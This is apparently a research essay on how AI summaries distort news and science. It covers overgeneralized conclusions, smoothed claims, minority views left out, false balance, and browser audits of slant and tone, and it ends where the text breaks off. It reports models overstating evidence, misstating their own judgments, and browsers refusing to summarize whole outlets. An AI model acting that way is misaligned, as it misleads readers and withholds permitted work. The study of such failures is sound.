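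A summary loses nuance when it omits what the source says about how certain a claim is, where it holds, who makes it, what evidence supports it, or what positions people take. The 38-word summary of the invented rent-cap report loses nuance in all five of these ways.

| What is lost | The newspaper's report | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The researchers wrote that the cap "may" be to blame | Permits fell "after the city capped rents," with no mention of the researchers' doubt |
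| Scope | The team counted only large buildings | "Building permits" |
| Attribution | One tenants' union | "Tenants' groups" |
| Evidence | Landlords paid for the study | "One study" |
| Position | The union puts stable rents ahead of some lost construction | The cap "protects renters" |
| Position | A builders' cooperative would keep the cap but exempt small new buildings | Nothing |

A strict checker might object to "building permits" and "tenants' groups," since both terms are broader than the report's wording. The other losses are omissions, so there is no sentence for the checker to correct.

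Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, measure such losses by breaking a source into key points. Coverage is the share of the source's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that the source supports. Suppose a checker splits the rent-cap report into ten points: the 12% fall, the "may," the limit to large buildings, the funder, the second study, the landlords' complaint, their demand for repeal, the tenants' wish to keep the cap, their reason, and the cooperative's proposal. The summary includes five of these and hints at the tenants' reason. A lenient checker would give it 100% for faithfulness but only 50% for coverage, or 60% if the hint counts.

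Coverage gives every point the same weight, which is a weakness when the missing point is a qualification. Losing "may" changes the meaning of a claim that stays in the summary, while losing the landlords' demand for repeal would leave the other claims as they were. Researchers who study qualifications therefore tend to compare each conclusion's wording with the original.

### Conclusions that become broader

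Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the limits on who or what the researchers studied. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
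- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

The odds that a text contained such a generalized conclusion were about twice as high for the summaries as for the abstracts. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% had a generalized conclusion, and doubling those odds gives a probability of about 70%.

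Summaries from the Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not generalize significantly more than the abstracts, but the odds of generalizing were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3. When models changed the scope of a conclusion, they mostly broadened it. Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no generalized conclusion, and ChatGPT-4o introduced one in 48 of those. It narrowed the conclusion in only 3 of the other 20. Random errors would probably have produced more even rates of broadening and narrowing.

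Brevity does not seem to explain why AI summaries overgeneralize, because people who summarized the same material mostly avoided doing so. Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. The experts did not generalize significantly more than the articles themselves. A university press office, which has reasons to promote its university's research, might have generalized more than these experts did.

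Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. DeepSeek's summaries generalized the conclusions of 46 of 100 abstracts without the instruction and 87 with it, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

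Their strict measure counts even a change of tense that many readers would not notice, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader conclusion. Many of the broadened sentences also kept words such as "may" and "suggests." The study is therefore good evidence that models widened the scope of findings, but weak evidence that they deleted expressions of doubt. A missing limit may also matter more to some readers than to others, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements differently.

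The study covers only science, and its newest models date from early 2025. No one appears to have repeated it in 2026 with current models, but researchers have found related problems in newer systems.

### Overstated claims in newer systems

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines long reports that AI systems wrote from many sources, mostly to answer research questions. It calls a claim "smoothed" when the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence. For each claim, one AI agent collected supporting passages and another collected passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially misleading.

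Depending on the set of questions, 23% to 32% of claims scored at least 3 for two GPT-5.6 models, 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done best in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so a good result for one company's older models on one task is weak evidence of how its newer ones will do on another. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample of the claims gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those that the model had flagged.

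The systems dropped qualifications partly because they rarely read their sources. On one set of questions, Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and the GPT-5.6 model Luna opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share as much.

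A model can also leave out a judgment that it gives correctly when asked directly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked AI systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Most of the rest called the question open but said earlier papers had done much of the work. Of 43 claims that an earlier paper nearly answered the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

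These answers needed fewer hedges, so instructing models to hedge more would not have helped. Waiting for better models might not help either. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Assembling the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. A company could run similar checks on a news summary before displaying it, although Zyskind tested only questions about research.

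### Hedges in ordinary speech

News reports also contain the informal hedges people use in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medicine with AI summaries of them. As a share of all words, conversational hedges such as "maybe," "kind of" and "I feel that" fell by roughly four-fifths in the summaries, while formal hedges such as "possibility" and "not necessarily" became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply sound more confident.

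The change affected how another language model judged the videos. The model identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos from full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. Human readers might react differently, and the summarizer, Qwen2-7B, is a small model that is old by 2026 standards.

Suppose the landlords' spokesman had told the newspaper, "I feel like maybe the cap is scaring people off." Paraphrasing this as "Landlords blame the cap" would convey his opinion fairly but lose his doubt.

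### Whose views drop out

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Standard measures of summary quality were of little use to them, which they illustrated with an invented debate about office spending. John wants doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. A common similarity score was higher for a summary that left Ringo out (0.71) than for a legitimate paraphrase that included all three (0.62).

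They therefore used a different test. A separate model read only the summary and tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Three things affected how well a speech came through:

- **Speaking order.** Speakers in the middle of a debate did worst. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, two small models, ignored many of them entirely. The two Claude models favored early speakers, and GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.
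- **Language.** Summaries represented speeches in less widely used languages less faithfully than those in English. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, perhaps because the translators had already lost some of the content.
- **Party.** Speeches from left-of-center parties came through more fully, most clearly in the Claude models' summaries. The gap came mainly from omission. The summaries included less of what other parties had said but did not misrepresent them more.

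An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. A staged method did reduce it. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the results. The method did little to reduce the language and party gaps. Phi-4's preference for left-of-center parties became measurable only after the staged method had stopped it from ignoring so many speakers.

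Speaking order may matter less in a 1,000-word news report, because it is much shorter than a parliamentary debate. An AI answer that draws on eight web pages is more like a summary of a debate.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of ordinary people's opinions. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. They also asked whether respondents thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model represented these self-described minority opinions less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. The gap was no more than 0.002 between randomly chosen groups of the same relative sizes as the minority and the majority in a related test.

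In that related test, the researchers used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and most models represented those less well too. These opinions overlapped little with those of people who felt outnumbered, many of whom had written something fairly common, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. The researchers suggest that models overlook such opinions because people express them with less confidence. If so, a summarizer that favors firm statements will leave out these people's views along with their doubts.

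These gaps are consistent but small, and the scores came from a trained model whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Even a perfectly proportional summary would produce some gap, because it would give more room to common opinions and so resemble a typical majority opinion more closely. Neither this study nor the parliamentary one compared the AI summaries with human-written ones, so they cannot show whether a human writer with the same word limit would have left out the same people.

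### Sorting views before writing

When a model summarises conflicting opinions in one step, it selects the content and the wording at the same time. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separated the two tasks, using film reviews. A language model first recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot, script and performances. A formula then combined the verdicts, and a second model turned the result into prose.

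The formula selects the overall description that conflicts least with the individual critics. If three critics praise the plot and two dislike it, "good plot" conflicts with two critics and "bad plot" with three. Simply adding up the conflicts would therefore favor the majority, so the method also needs a way to record a mixed verdict. In Aghaebe and colleagues' version, the formula averages descriptions that tie for the least conflict.

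The method helped weak models most. Another language model scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it showed disagreement. The smallest LLaMA model scored 1.18 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.42 with the sorted verdicts. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 6.36 to 6.71, while GPT-5's fell from 6.66 to 5.13. Strong models may already handle disagreement well enough that a fixed procedure removes detail.

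News disputes are also harder to sort than film reviews, because critics all judge the same film and the researchers had chosen the aspects in advance. In the rent-cap case, a table with one column for keeping the cap and another for its effect on building would group the builders' cooperative with the tenants' union. The table would omit the cooperative's proposal to exempt small new buildings unless someone added a column for exemptions.

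To summarize the views of one political side at a time, Ri and colleagues instead had a model write nine drafts and picked the one that another model rated highest for coverage and faithfulness. This worked better than asking models to debate or revise their own answers, which brought only marginal gains over a simple prompt. Training the model on the chosen drafts improved its summaries further, especially their faithfulness. Without that training, a search engine would have to generate nine drafts for each summary it showed.

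### Proportion and false balance

These methods help a summarizer keep track of views, but they do not determine how much space each view deserves. An obvious rule, representing views in proportion to their support, is hard to apply in a short summary. If 10% of a city's residents hold a view, its share of a three-sentence summary is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of a sentence. A summarizer that works in whole sentences can either omit the view or give it a third of the summary, more than three times its share. A full sentence would be proportional only in a summary of ten sentences.

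*Generative Social Choice* (2025) develops a rule for texts with a length limit. In its simplest form, if *n* people share a summary of *B* words, a statement of *c* words qualifies for inclusion when at least *c* × *n* / *B* of them support it. If 1,000 residents shared the 38-word summary, the ten-word statement "Small builders would keep it but exempt small new buildings" would need 10 × 1,000 / 38, or 264 supporters after rounding up. With 100 supporters, it would qualify only if the summary were at least 100 words long.

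Writers can partly avoid this problem by using a short clause. "Small builders want an exemption" is five words, or 13% of the summary, which is close to a 10% share. But a clause that short has no room for the builders' reasons or their number, and the words used for a viewpoint leave fewer for qualifications.

Giving a minority view too much room can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant when there is a clear consensus or the evidence favors one side. It adds that the problem often comes from journalists' honest wish to show both sides. *Generative Social Choice* warns that giving a claim and its denial equal space can be highly misleading when support for them is unequal.

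However, one definition concerns evidence and the other the number of supporters, and the rule "represent views in proportion" does not specify which to use. Counting supporters makes some sense for a question of value, such as whether stable rents matter more than new construction, although a small group that could lose its homes may deserve more attention than its size alone would justify. But counting supporters can produce the wrong answer to a question of fact. If 80% of residents believed that the cap had halved construction and every study contradicted this, a summary proportional to opinion would give most of its space to a mistaken belief.

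According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), generative social choice was then the only method with verifiable guarantees of representation. But it guarantees people representation whether or not they are right.

Weighting views by the evidence for them works better for factual questions. Suppose nine studies of rent caps found no change in building and one found a fall. "Some studies found a fall, while others found no change" is true but wrongly suggests that the evidence is evenly split. "One of the ten studies found a fall" is shorter and corrects that impression. But a summarizer can't simply count studies, because the count would mislead in the opposite direction if the one study were much larger or better than the others.

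The second version also shows a better way to handle proportion, which is to state how much support a view has instead of expressing it through the amount of space the view gets. Words such as "most," "a few" or "one of ten" add little length, but a summary can use them only if the source gives the numbers. The rent-cap report gives none for its three groups, so a model that wrote "most residents" would be inventing a fact.

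AI systems do not always lean toward false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not retreat from the scientific consensus when a user signaled doubt about it. For some models this steadiness was accidental, and it did not carry over reliably to other subjects or to later turns of the conversation. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, found that roughly 50% to 80% of their answers to questions from public debates were one-sided, as were 55% to 95% of those from slower "deep research" modes. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same question. Instructing such systems to avoid false balance could make them more one-sided.

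### When an omission is a distortion

Defenders of AI summaries can fairly reply that every summary omits things, and that no 38-word version will satisfy everyone it describes. Leaving something out does not by itself make a summary distorted.

A workable test is whether restoring the missing detail would change a reasonable reader's answer to the question the summary addresses. Naming the university behind the study probably would not, but saying that the study covered only large buildings could, because it might explain why the two studies disagree.

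Length is a weaker excuse than it seems. This version of the summary also has 38 words:

> A landlord-funded study found that permits for large buildings fell 12% after the city capped rents, possibly because of the cap. Another study found no change. Landlords want repeal, tenants want the cap kept, and small builders want an exemption.

The new version restores the doubt, the scope, the funder and the third position, but it leaves out the landlords' complaint and the tenants' reason for supporting the cap. A tenant could object that it hides the disagreement about values, and the objection would be sound if the question were whether the city should keep the cap.

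The same omission can therefore be harmless in one summary and misleading in another. For the search "did the rent cap reduce homebuilding," the original summary loses little by leaving out the builders' cooperative, because the cooperative's preferences are not evidence about permits. If the resident had asked what the city should do about the cap, leaving out the cooperative would have hidden one of the three choices.

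## How summaries change the slant and tone of reporting

A summary can keep all the facts and viewpoints in a report and still change how it sounds. In the rent-cap case, a summarizer could write that landlords "warn the cap is choking off new homes" or that they "say the cap discourages building." Both versions convey the landlords' complaint, but "choking off" is more alarming. Slant (a text's lean toward one political side) and tone (the emotion its wording conveys) can each affect how an event is framed.

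### Google's snippets in 2018

Software could change the slant of a page even when it only copied text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, tested whether Google's extracts were more partisan than the pages they came from. They built a list of partisan phrases from the speeches and letters of 20 Democratic and 19 Republican politicians, and scored each phrase by how often each party used it:

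score = (R − D) / (R + D)

R is the phrase's frequency in Republican texts and D its frequency in Democratic texts. A phrase that only Republicans use scores 1, and one that only Democrats use scores −1. "Death tax" scored 0.98 and "climate crisis" −0.91. The score of a snippet or page is the average score of the partisan phrases it contains, excluding any words from the search.

In October 2018 the researchers ran 88,745 searches, starting from politicians' names and partisan phrases, and collected 820,795 snippets along with the pages they came from. They could score only the pairs where both the snippet and the page contained partisan phrases, which were 17% or 33% of the total, depending on how partisan a phrase had to be to count. Of these pairs, 54% to 58% had a snippet that leaned further in the page's direction than the page did, and 19% to 24% had one that leaned the opposite way.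 In only 3% to 4% did the snippet lean less than the page, and in the rest it leaned about the same.

Hu and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Google intended this. Its software was more likely to select text near the top of a page, where journalists tend to put partisan terms and quotations from politicians.

Averaging probably contributed too, because the average snippet contained one or two partisan phrases, while the average page contained 30 to 52. Suppose a page has 30 partisan phrases, of which 20 score 0.8 and 10 score −0.8. Its average is (20 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.8) / 30, or about 0.27. A snippet that copies one of these phrases at random has a two-thirds chance of scoring 0.8, which counts as amplifying the slant, and a one-third chance of scoring −0.8, which counts as reversing it. The audit's results roughly match this pattern. But many such snippets would average about 0.27,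 the same as the page. The audit is therefore good evidence that a single snippet is often more one-sided than its page, but weaker evidence that snippets pushed readers as a whole in one direction.

Hu and colleagues suggested that search engines could reduce partisan language by rewriting pages instead of copying from them. AI browsers now do this.

### How the browser audit worked

Xia and colleagues published their audit of browser summaries in July 2026. They sampled 1,000 political articles from January 2024 to June 2025 from each of 15 American outlets: five on the left, such as CNN, five in the center, such as Reuters, and five on the right, such as Fox News. In February and March 2026, an automated program opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and requested the browser's standard summary. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles.

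The researchers also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. The results therefore don't cover two outlets whose articles might have changed a lot. The refusals are also a form of gatekeeping, since they affected whole outlets rather than particular articles.

The summaries were fairly faithful to the articles, which supported 82.8% of the summary sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%) and Chrome the lowest (76.6%). The outlet's politics made almost no difference. In a hand check of 90 summaries, nine contained a made-up claim. Milder errors, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person, were more common.

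To measure slant and tone, Xia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate each article and summary for political slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right, stance toward each party, and the strength of any anger or fear. A smaller program labeled whether each text was negative. Human annotators then checked the labels for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2's labels matched a human annotator's 80% of the time for slant, 92% for stance toward Democrats, 82% for stance toward Republicans, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Two human annotators agreed on slant only 79% of the time, so on that measure the model did about as well as a second person. Still, 100 texts is a small sample for validating labels on more than 55,000.

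The choice of model used to label articles can greatly affect how much slant a study finds. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had three models label the same BBC coverage from before the war between Israel and Hamas. BERT, an older language model, labeled 40% of it right-leaning and 19% left-leaning. DeepSeek labeled 41% left-leaning, and Gemini labeled 89% neutral. Xia and colleagues used the same model to label both articles and summaries, so their comparison of the two is more reliable than their figure for how many articles had a slant.

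### Less slant and much less anger

| What the label measured | Articles with the trait that got a milder summary | Articles without the trait whose summary gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | Under 5% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These are averages across the three browsers. Most slanted articles kept their slant, but summaries were much more likely to weaken a trait than to introduce one.

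Labeling errors could exaggerate this pattern. If GPT-5.2 wrongly called a neutral article slanted and then labeled its summary correctly, the summary would seem to have removed a slant that was never there. The total number of texts with each label is less vulnerable to this problem:

| Share of texts with the label | Original articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted left or right | 39% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
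| Expressing anger | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Expressing fear | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

By this count, Edge clearly reduced slant and Comet barely did. All three browsers reduced anger substantially.

Part of the reduction in slant may be harmless. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore opinions that a writer only quotes or describes when labeling slant. Under this rule, a column calling the rent cap a disaster is slanted, but a summary beginning "The columnist argues that the cap is a disaster" is not, because the summarizer is reporting someone else's view. The label changes even though the reader still learns what the columnist thinks.

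Some summaries conveyed more fear than the original articles because they presented claims more bluntly and with less hedging. An MSNBC article took 20 paragraphs to discuss whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks" from federal spending cuts, and it quoted both sides. Its summaries opened with the claim that the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article began with the news that a fire was under control, while its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

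On some contested topics, summaries were little or no less frightening than the articles. On immigration, they added fear to 22% of the articles that had none and reduced it in 17% of those that had some. The two rates were also close for crime and for Israel and the Middle East.

### Why pro-Republican articles changed more

Summaries toned down articles that favored Republicans more often than articles that criticized them. On average, 41.2% of the 835 pro-Republican articles received a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of the 4,203 anti-Republican articles. For Democrats, the rates were nearly equal, at 34.9% for favorable articles and 33.3% for critical ones.

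Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They concluded that the pattern came at least partly from the articles. Writers often convey approval through positive wording or one-sided quotations, which are easy to drop from a summary. But criticism is often the substance of the story, as in an article about a senator's broken promises, so a summary has to include it.

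That fits the Republican figures, but it also predicts a gap for Democrats, where there was hardly any. The researchers add that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, so a summarizer can more easily leave it out. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, while 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This overlap is too small to explain much. For it to produce the observed 33.3% and 22.6%, summaries would have to tone down criticism about 93% of the time in articles that also praised the other party and about 11% of the time in articles that didn't, assuming both rates were the same whichever party the article criticized. Those rates are hard to believe. The explanation could still be partly right, because criticism can also be a side theme in an article that praises nobody, but a reading of 20 articles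 can't establish how much it explains.

Differences between articles can't explain why Edge behaved differently from Chrome and Comet, because all three browsers summarized the same ones. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome's rates were 28% and 30%, and Comet's were 19% and 21%. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary," but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic articles. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased toward softening pro-Republican content. Outsiders can't tell whether any such bias comes from the model's training or Microsoft's instructions.

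Which party benefits from the summaries depends on the measure. Edge's summaries included 832 fewer anti-Republican texts than the original articles and 365 fewer pro-Republican ones, so Republicans faced less criticism overall. But the ratio of anti-Republican to pro-Republican texts rose from about five in the original articles to about seven in Edge's summaries. It stayed at about five in Comet's. The ratio of anti-Democratic to pro-Democratic texts fell in all three browsers' summaries, from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.6.

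The direction of the shift also varied by topic. On immigration, 10% of neutral articles received a left-leaning summary and 2% a right-leaning one. On Israel and the Middle East, summaries toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, which moved the coverage to the right.

### Evidence from other models and human summaries

Xia and colleagues did not test summaries written by people, so their audit can't show whether AI or mere brevity removed the anger.

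In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models with summaries by human writers. They had three GPT models vote on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it promoted a particular interpretation of the event, and corrected the totals using 320 summaries that experts had labeled. About 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, had a higher rate. One human-written summary reported a study's finding that South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model wrote that South Africa had been "hit by a growing scandal."

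These results are consistent with the browser audit. "Growing scandal" dramatizes the story without favoring a political party, so it would count as framing but not as partisan slant. A one-sentence summary also has room for only one angle, while a browser summary has room for several. Finally, the BBC requires its journalists to be impartial, so they set a stricter standard than many of the outlets in the American sample would have.

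Older models also changed tone in both directions. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined four models' summaries of 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews. Another model rated each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's rating differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases. Between 9% and 13% of all summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. The models, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, were already dated in 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

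Alessa and colleagues also tested whether models rely too much on the start of a text, as Google's snippet software did. They divided each interview into thirds and compared the summary's wording and meaning with each part. Only 4% to 6% of summaries were clearly closer to the opening than to the middle. The measured bias is small, but it could still matter for a report like the one on the rent cap, where the study's funder appears six paragraphs down. Summarizing each third separately and then combining the results was one of the more promising remedies they tried.

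### Whether newer models move toward the center

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine more recent models in two ways. First, the models labeled 12,000 articles as left, center or right. The articles were divided equally among the three categories according to AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The commercial models labeled too many articles "center". The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

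The models also summarized 1,000 other articles, and Gemini 3 Pro labeled the slant of each summary. When Gemini read the full articles, its labels matched the AllSides labels only about 47% of the time. The match rate was 41% to 44% for summaries from the five commercial models when they were instructed to summarize faithfully. Most of the mismatch therefore existed before summarizing, which may account for only a few percentage points.

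The evidence was clearer when the models were told to take a side. Gemini classified 83% of Grok 4's attempts at right-leaning summaries as right-leaning, but only 32% to 61% of those from the other four commercial models. For left-leaning summaries, the figures were 95% for Grok 4 and 52% to 89% for the others. Gemini classified most of the summaries that missed the requested slant as centrist. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models use political language cautiously, and that Grok 4's training is less restrictive. They did not test this explanation, but the differences between models suggest that a developer's choices affect how far a system moves toward the center.

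That movement may not extend to every kind of writing. *Fair or Framed?* examined 10,850 news articles that seven models had written from collections of opinions on public issues. The articles often leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions were balanced. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view. A browser summarizer works from a finished article, which probably limits such changes. An AI answer that merges opinions from several pages is closer to the task in this study.

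### Hard cases for neutrality

A text with calm wording can still mislead, as the following invented report of an atrocity illustrates. The report says that soldiers shot 40 villagers who had surrendered. It calls the killings a massacre and quotes a father who calls the soldiers murderers. A summarizer could remove the anger in at least two ways:

> Soldiers shot 40 villagers who had surrendered, according to survivors.

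> Forty villagers died during a military operation.

The version with the survivors keeps the act, the people responsible and the fact that the victims were defenseless, all of which the version about a military operation leaves out. A test for anger would probably score both the same.

Some words combine a fact with a judgment. Calling an attack by soldiers a "massacre" condemns them, but it also tells readers that they killed many people who could not defend themselves. Similarly, when a report quotes an angry father, his anger is part of the news, and the reporter isn't necessarily taking his side. Yet Xia and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 only how much anger a report expressed, without separating the reporter's feelings from those of the people quoted. A summary that left out the father could therefore count as an improvement.

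This problem could affect many summaries of violent events. In the audit, negative articles about crime, guns, the war in Ukraine, and Israel and the Middle East were significantly more likely to receive a neutral summary than those in the researchers' miscellaneous group. The figures don't distinguish summaries that lost only angry wording from those that also lost facts. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a summarizing method that preserves more of a journalist's morally charged words without lowering the summary's overall quality. This method would help keep "massacre," but it would preserve a propagandist's loaded words just as well.

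Summaries of opinion columns can also present a disputed opinion as fact. Suppose a columnist writes, "This cap is strangling our city," and a summarizer turns it into "The rent cap has sharply reduced homebuilding." The new sentence sounds more objective, but it leaves out that this is the columnist's view. "A columnist argues that the cap is strangling the city" keeps the strong language and is fairer, because readers know whose opinion it is.

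Of the original articles in the audit, 996 consisted mainly of opinions or personal stories, but only 270 to 361 summaries per browser had the same label. Some of the other summaries presumably attributed the opinion properly, while others may have removed it or turned it into fact. The audit's measure of personal tone can't distinguish between these cases. In one example the researchers give, Comet reported that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something was misleading, while Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" before giving a milder version of its argument. Edge's wording is more neutral about Trump, but it makes the article seem more balanced than it was.

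A neutral tone can also mislead when the evidence favors one side. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, use this episode to evaluate models that write political news. They argue that journalism requires more than neutrality, and that a model fails if it repeats the claim without signaling that it is false, leaves out an important public incident, or denies the claim without giving evidence or context.

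A summary could state that Trump accused the immigrants of eating pets and the moderators disagreed. Its tone would favor neither side, but it would omit that the claim was false. "Trump falsely claimed" is more accurate but also critical of a Republican, so Xia and colleagues' test of partisan stance could count the loss of "falsely" as a reduction in bias. This is one reason not to treat the 22.6% rate for anti-Republican articles as too low. A good summary should keep an article's criticism if it is true and central to the story.

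### Milder news and missing signals

Xia and colleagues offer a favorable and an unfavorable reading of their results. On the favorable reading, AI summaries spare people some of the hostility that partisan news can encourage and the negativity that drives many away from politics. The summaries were also clearer than 80.3% of the articles that were hard to follow. They removed clickbait from 86.6% of the articles that used it, although only 2% of the sample did.

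On the unfavorable reading, tone and emphasis carry information because they show how urgent a journalist considers an event and can reveal the journalist's sympathies. The summaries were also less engaging than the originals for 78.0% of the most engaging articles, which could discourage people from reading further.

Hu and colleagues anticipated this dispute, noting that searchers can at least take a partisan snippet as a warning about the page behind it, though the website's name may be warning enough. The publisher's name may also be warning enough with a browser summary, because it stays on the screen with the article. An AI answer removes more of these signals. It may present an advocacy group's claim and a news agency's finding in the same even tone, with only small links to show that they came from different sources.

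The favorable reading is therefore more convincing for a browser summary of a routine news report than for an AI answer that draws on columns and campaign material. A summarizer can also reduce hostility without hiding the writer's position. "A columnist who opposes the rent cap argues that it discourages building" is calmer than the original column, and readers still know which side the columnist is on.

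## Whether many readers end up with the same account

Premise 5 of the gatekeeping argument is that a few systems serve very many readers, so the differences between summaries and reporting do not cancel out. When one newspaper gets a fact wrong, people who read another can correct its readers, but if everyone relies on the same summary, nobody has another account to check it against. The premise is about homogenization, a fall in the variety of accounts across a readership. This can happen even if each reader stays almost as well informed as before.

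### Twenty facts and one summary

Suppose a dispute has 20 relevant facts and each of several local outlets reports a different eight. A resident who reads one outlet learns eight facts, while residents together can learn all 20. If everyone instead reads an AI summary with the same six facts, each resident learns two fewer, but together they may learn 14 fewer.

Residents would miss all 14 of the other facts only if none of them read anything else. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 27 of every 100 searches with an AI Overview still led to a click, so some residents would probably learn other facts and could pass them on. If a rival system chose a different six, the two summaries together could contain up to 12 facts.

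Residents also benefit by having more facts in common. If each outlet had picked its eight facts at random from the twenty, readers of two different outlets would have shared 8 × 8 / 20, or 3.2, facts on average. With the summary they share six. This makes them more likely to be arguing about the same things, although they collectively know less.

A single summary also exposes all its readers to the same errors. Suppose 1,000 residents divide equally among ten outlets, and each outlet independently has a 10% chance of misreporting who funded a study. On average, 100 residents will be misinformed. If all 1,000 read one summary with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

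Homogenization can affect the sources that AI systems use, the claims in their answers, or the ideas that readers take away. Any of these can become more uniform without the others doing so. Ten different sources can all make the same claim, and two people can read the same summary and draw opposite conclusions.

### How concentrated the sources are

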